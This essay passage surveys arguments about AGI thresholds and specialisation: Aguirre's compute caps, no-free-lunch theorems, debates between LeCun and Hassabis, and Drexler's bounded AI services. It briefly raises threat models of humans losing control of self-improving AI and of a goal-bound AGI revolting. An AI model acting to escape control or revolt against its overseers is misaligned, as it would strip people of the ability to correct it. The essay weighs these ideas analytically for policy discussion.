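A real threshold would give governments a natural place to set a limit. Companies could go on building specialised systems for medicine or weather, and the law would forbid only systems that cross the threshold. *Close the Gates*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024), is the best-known proposal of this kind. It argues that people can have nearly all the benefits they want from AI without training networks that outdo almost everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Aguirre expected people to lose control of such systems soon after building them, especially because the systems could improve themselves.

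His proposal has two main limits. The first is on total training computation. He estimated that GPT-4 and its rivals took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and matched typical people at many tasks, so he thought this number might mark the boundary between human and superhuman ability. The second is on how fast a network may run, since about 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second are enough to handle text at human speed. In a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he suggested caps of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training and 10<sup>20</sup> a second for running. He also said that the danger lies in systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent at once, so a system with only two of these properties could be acceptable.

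Aguirre does not share Deutsch's view that general intelligence arrives in a jump. He wrote in 2024 that general-purpose AI had already arrived, and that people should not necessarily expect a breakthrough to something fundamentally different. Deutsch thinks AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, but Aguirre gave only a 20 per cent chance that matching human originality would take new techniques. Aguirre compared his 10<sup>25</sup> operations to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium, where being above or below a threshold matters a great deal, but the comparison is an illustration, not evidence that AI has a critical mass.

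Not everyone who believes in a threshold wants a ban. Deutsch thinks that an AGI would be a person, and that building one with fixed goals would be a kind of slavery that would sooner or later provoke a revolt. He wants people to bring AGIs into society with full rights. Yudkowsky and Soares want development to stop well before it becomes dangerous, and because nobody knows where that point is, they would set the limit very low. They suggest that anyone with more computing power than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 should have to accept international monitoring.

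The usual objection is that generality comes in degrees, with no obvious place to draw a legal line between narrow and general systems. AlphaFold is clearly narrow, but Anthropic's protein project used a general model to run narrow ones, and only about a third of its instructions concerned proteins. Legislators who wanted to allow AI for drug discovery would have to decide whether the system may read scientific papers, write code and manage a budget. A system that may do these things can also do much else, but forbidding them would give up some of the medical benefits that Aguirre wants to keep.

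A cap on computation doesn't require regulators to define general intelligence, because inspectors can count chips and hours. But it limits a model's abilities only indirectly. Aguirre notes that developers need considerably less computation if they start from an existing model, and that extra software and tools make a trained model more capable. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a developer could stay within the same cap and build a model that would originally have needed 32 times as much computation as the cap allows. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to keep abilities from rising.

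A legal limit on AI can be useful even if general intelligence has no sharp threshold. Speed limits save lives, although nothing special happens to a car at 70 miles an hour. A limit only needs to be clear and roughly in the right place. Without a sharp threshold, the choice of where to set it is more arbitrary and easier to lobby against. If there is a threshold that nobody has detected, setting the limit in the wrong place would be far more harmful.

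Timing has been the harder problem for Aguirre's version. In an early draft of *Close the Gates*, he wrote that no general model could reason reliably through many steps, but he had to withdraw the sentence when OpenAI previewed o1 before he had finished revising. He drew his line just beyond the best systems of 2024. Models on sale to the public have since contributed the main ideas to research in computer science, so a government that adopted his original line today would have to take existing products off the market as well as stop new ones.

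## The view that capable AI will be specialised

Aguirre would need a law to make companies keep building specialised AI. Other researchers expect the best AI to be specialised even without one, because they think no system can be the best at everything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, make the fullest recent argument for this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They think an AI system for folding both proteins and laundry is highly unlikely to beat a specialised system at either task.

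### Good at chess, for a person

Most definitions of AGI take people as the standard, but Goldfeder and colleagues object that people are specialists too. Evolution suited people to tasks that affected their survival, such as walking and recognising objects, so these feel easy even though engineers have struggled to make robots do them. Chess feels hard, but a program that beats Magnus Carlsen is not especially difficult to write. Goldfeder and colleagues consider people bad at chess in general, and Carlsen good at it only compared with other people.

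Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. This is a little too strong, since people have noticed the limits that the paper gives as examples, such as their difficulty in finding their way by echoes. The researchers accept that people can learn a remarkable range of skills, but only skills that evolution prepared them for. Advanced mathematics is an awkward case for this view, because hunter-gatherers had no use for it.

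The paper also criticises the usual definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition covers only economically valuable work, and testing whether a system meets it would require an ever-growing list of jobs. A system that did well at every computable task would be truly general, but nobody could build it with limited resources. The paper instead proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Progress would mean learning new tasks faster. The paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

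This aim is closer to generality than the paper's title suggests. ENIAC's users made their machine more general by cutting the time it took to set up a new problem, and how quickly a system learns a new task is a similar measure of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can learn almost anything useful and then specialises, much as AlphaZero's method produced separate champions for chess and Go. AlphaZero took nine hours to learn chess. A language model can start a new job after reading one sentence, but it may do the job less well. Comparing their speeds makes sense only at a fixed level of skill, which Goldfeder and colleagues set above human level.

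### Every rule is right half the time

The paper's main theoretical support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. According to the theorem, all methods of learning do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

Suppose that three emails, A, B and C, each have the label 1 (spam) or 0 (not spam). A program sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. There are eight possible ways to label the emails, and this is how three simple rules would do:

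| A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" | "Always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Right |

All 16 possible rules are right four times out of eight. The rows form four pairs that agree on A and B, such as the top two. A rule's guess depends only on A and B, so it is the same for both rows of a pair. C is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, so the guess is right exactly once per pair.

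The same thing happens if the program keeps learning as it goes. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule is right all three times in one history, wrong all three times in another, wrong once in three others and wrong twice in the remaining three, so it is right half the time on average. A rule that expects tomorrow's breakfast to be like today's therefore does no better on average than one that expects the opposite.

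Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no single method can be best at every problem, and that a method outperforms others by fitting the problem it faces. Both conclusions are correct, but the theorem gives no advantage to specialists either. The rule "same as B" is specialised for emails that resemble the one before, and it also scores four out of eight. It does better only if such emails are more common than others, so that if C matches B nine times in ten, the rule is right 90 per cent of the time. The case for specialised AI therefore depends on which problems people have, and on whether one method can suit most of them.

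### The problems people have

Counting all eight rows equally means assuming the labels of A and B provide no information about C. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who has seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years. If all sequences of colours were equally likely, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

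Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems are not an argument for weighting all problems equally. He adds that rejecting equal weights does not by itself justify any particular method. Its supporters still have to assume something about how the method matches the problems it will be used on.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite a version of the theorem about searching for the best of many possible answers. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe when it holds for a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling the scores among the possible answers to any problem in the set must produce a problem that is also in the set. Finding short delivery routes does not meet this condition. Swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes a route's length only slightly, but after a shuffle, nearly identical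 routes would have unrelated lengths, which no road map could produce. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

Problems from different fields also share some structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured this structure by how far a computer can compress the data. "A million ones" is a short description of a very long string, but a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. Nearly all possible strings are like the coin tosses, and at most about one in 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. Yet the labels in many real datasets, from several fields, compress well.

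A network that favours simple patterns can therefore be useful outside the field it was designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays into a small picture, with one pixel per column. They then trained networks designed for photographs on these pictures. The networks predicted the labels well, even though neighbouring pixels had no real connection. GPT-3 also gave much higher probabilities to number sequences generated by simple formulas than to those generated by complicated ones. Even untrained language models favoured repetitive sequences.

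These experiments show that one kind of learner can handle many tasks, but not that it will be the best at any of them. Goldblum and colleagues partly address this gap by having software choose a specialist for each task. They calculate that a program could compare 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and pick the best. There is a more than 99 per cent chance that the chosen model's error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test examples. They acknowledge that training so many models would be prohibitively expensive. But if software can reliably choose a specialist for each new task, the software and its specialists together make up a general system.

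### Sharing the cost of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialisation. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. They compare this to biology, where a generalist species has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

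However, AI developers do not need to cover infinitely many tasks, and useful tasks overlap. Suppose that each of 100 tasks takes 100 units of computing to learn, and that 90 of those units go on things every task requires, such as language and arithmetic. Training 100 separate systems would need 10,000 units. A single system that learned the shared part once, then the remaining 10 units' worth for each task, would need 90 + 100 × 10, or 1,090.

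This saving does not show that a single general model is better, because developers could also train the common part once, make 100 copies and specialise each copy for 10 units, for the same total of 1,090. The choice depends on whether learning all the tasks together helps or harms a model. Goldfeder and colleagues point to "negative transfer", in which training a network for one task makes it worse at another because the two require different changes to its weights. They also note that some large models send each input to only part of the network, which they count as specialisation. But a customer who uses such a model for both translation and accounts still has one general model. If specialised parts inside a model are enough to confirm the paper's view, hardly any successful AI could count against that view.

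Comparing complete systems is a better test, and the results are mixed. General models overtook a hand-specialised system in programming, but specialised models still forecast the weather and predict protein structures better than general ones. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's bitter lesson that methods which use more computing beat human expertise, but they think a protein model will still gain from concentrating on proteins. The evidence supports specialisation for some kinds of data, but not for AI as a whole.

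### LeCun and Hassabis

The paper also continues an argument between LeCun and Demis Hassabis from December 2025, which The Decoder reported. Hassabis had distinguished general intelligence from universal intelligence and defended the word "general" by comparing brains and large AI models to Turing machines. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

The February paper replies that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its time, memory and attention are limited, so it can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems.

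LeCun's argument shows that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. A picture of 10 by 10 dots, each black or white, can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. If someone labelled every picture 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, the complete list of labels would not fit on all the world's computers. No brain could learn that task, but no specialised AI system could either, and nobody needs it done. The argument is therefore compatible with people being able to learn most useful tasks.

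Much of the remaining disagreement is about wording. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in all domains, but he objected to the word "general". Hassabis had accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. Both men think that brains have practical limits and that machines can match brains.

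Their disagreement about how and when this will happen is factual. LeCun called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". He thinks that predicting the next token works for text because the number of possible words is small enough for a model to give each one a probability. A video has far too many possible next frames for this, and much of their detail is unpredictable. He therefore wants AI to predict a simplified description of a scene and use it to plan. Recent results in mathematics do not test this claim, because it concerns the physical world.

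Hassabis is more optimistic, but his remark about Turing machines was about what AI models could learn, not what they can do now. At Davos in January 2026, he said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). In May, The Decoder reported that he thought AGI was possible within five years. Experiments can show whether language models learn to plan in the physical world, but not whether a brain deserves to be called general.

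### Whether general AI is already here

In the 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego concluded that existing models have general intelligence. They agree with LeCun that nobody can do everything, but they infer from this that general intelligence does not require doing everything, rather than that people are not general.

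They look for breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within those fields. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they do not require perfection, mastery of every field, similarity to a human mind or superhuman ability. They do not require a working body either. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

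Chen and his colleagues judge models by increasingly demanding evidence, as people judge one another, and describe three levels:

- At the Turing-test level, a model can read, write and hold a reasonable conversation. In a study from March 2025, GPT-4.5 passed as human 73 per cent of the time.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
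- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people have ever made.

They concluded that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that asking for the third would exclude almost everyone.

The comparison with individual people helps in interpreting the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to match the freelancer on nearly six projects in ten, but each freelancer was working in their own trade. Hardly any individual could match professional architects, animators and game designers on four projects in ten, so the failures don't show that the model lacks general intelligence.

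The weakness of this case is treating the same results as equally good evidence for people and for models. People who can solve olympiad problems can nearly always manage much easier tasks too, so nobody needs to test them on those. A model's abilities may not go together like this. LeCun told Manyika that a language model can seem brilliant and then fail on a basic idea because its training did not include that version of the question. Bergen himself says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Good results in several fields therefore leave more doubt about a model's other abilities than they would about a person's.

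### Many services or one system

Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialised systems into larger ones when a job requires it. K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, had developed a similar idea much further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. To develop a drug, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third predict their side effects.

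AI services would also develop new services, so the collection could grow until it covered every task people wanted done, including AI research, without any one system that could do them all. Drexler argued that AI could also improve rapidly in this way, as people used better research tools to build better services. None of these services would need long-term goals of its own, and people could check each one against its task.

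A general system may be cheaper to build because useful tasks share so much knowledge. This only partly answers the view that capable AI will be specialised, since developers can make specialised copies of a shared model. These copies can also be smaller and cheaper to run. A company that sorts a million letters a day may save money by training a small model for that job, just as a custom chip recovers its cost once enough people use it.

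A clearer advantage of a general system is that people can direct it more easily. With separate services, somebody has to divide the job, choose a service for each part, convert the output of one into the input of the next, and notice when two results conflict. If 50 services can each pass work to any other, there are 50 × 49, or 2,450, possible handovers. A common format would simplify the conversions, but somebody would still have to understand the whole job. An AI system that could coordinate the services for almost any job would already be very general.

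Anthropic's protein project combined the two approaches, since Claude, a general model, directed design programs that were bounded services of the kind Drexler described.

Drexler thought that planning could be a bounded service too, with competing systems proposing plans and people choosing between them. This would keep people in charge, but they would have to read the plans and decide each time. In the protein project, Claude made such choices itself. The specialised programs it directed stayed within their bounds, but Claude had much of the freedom that Drexler had hoped to avoid.
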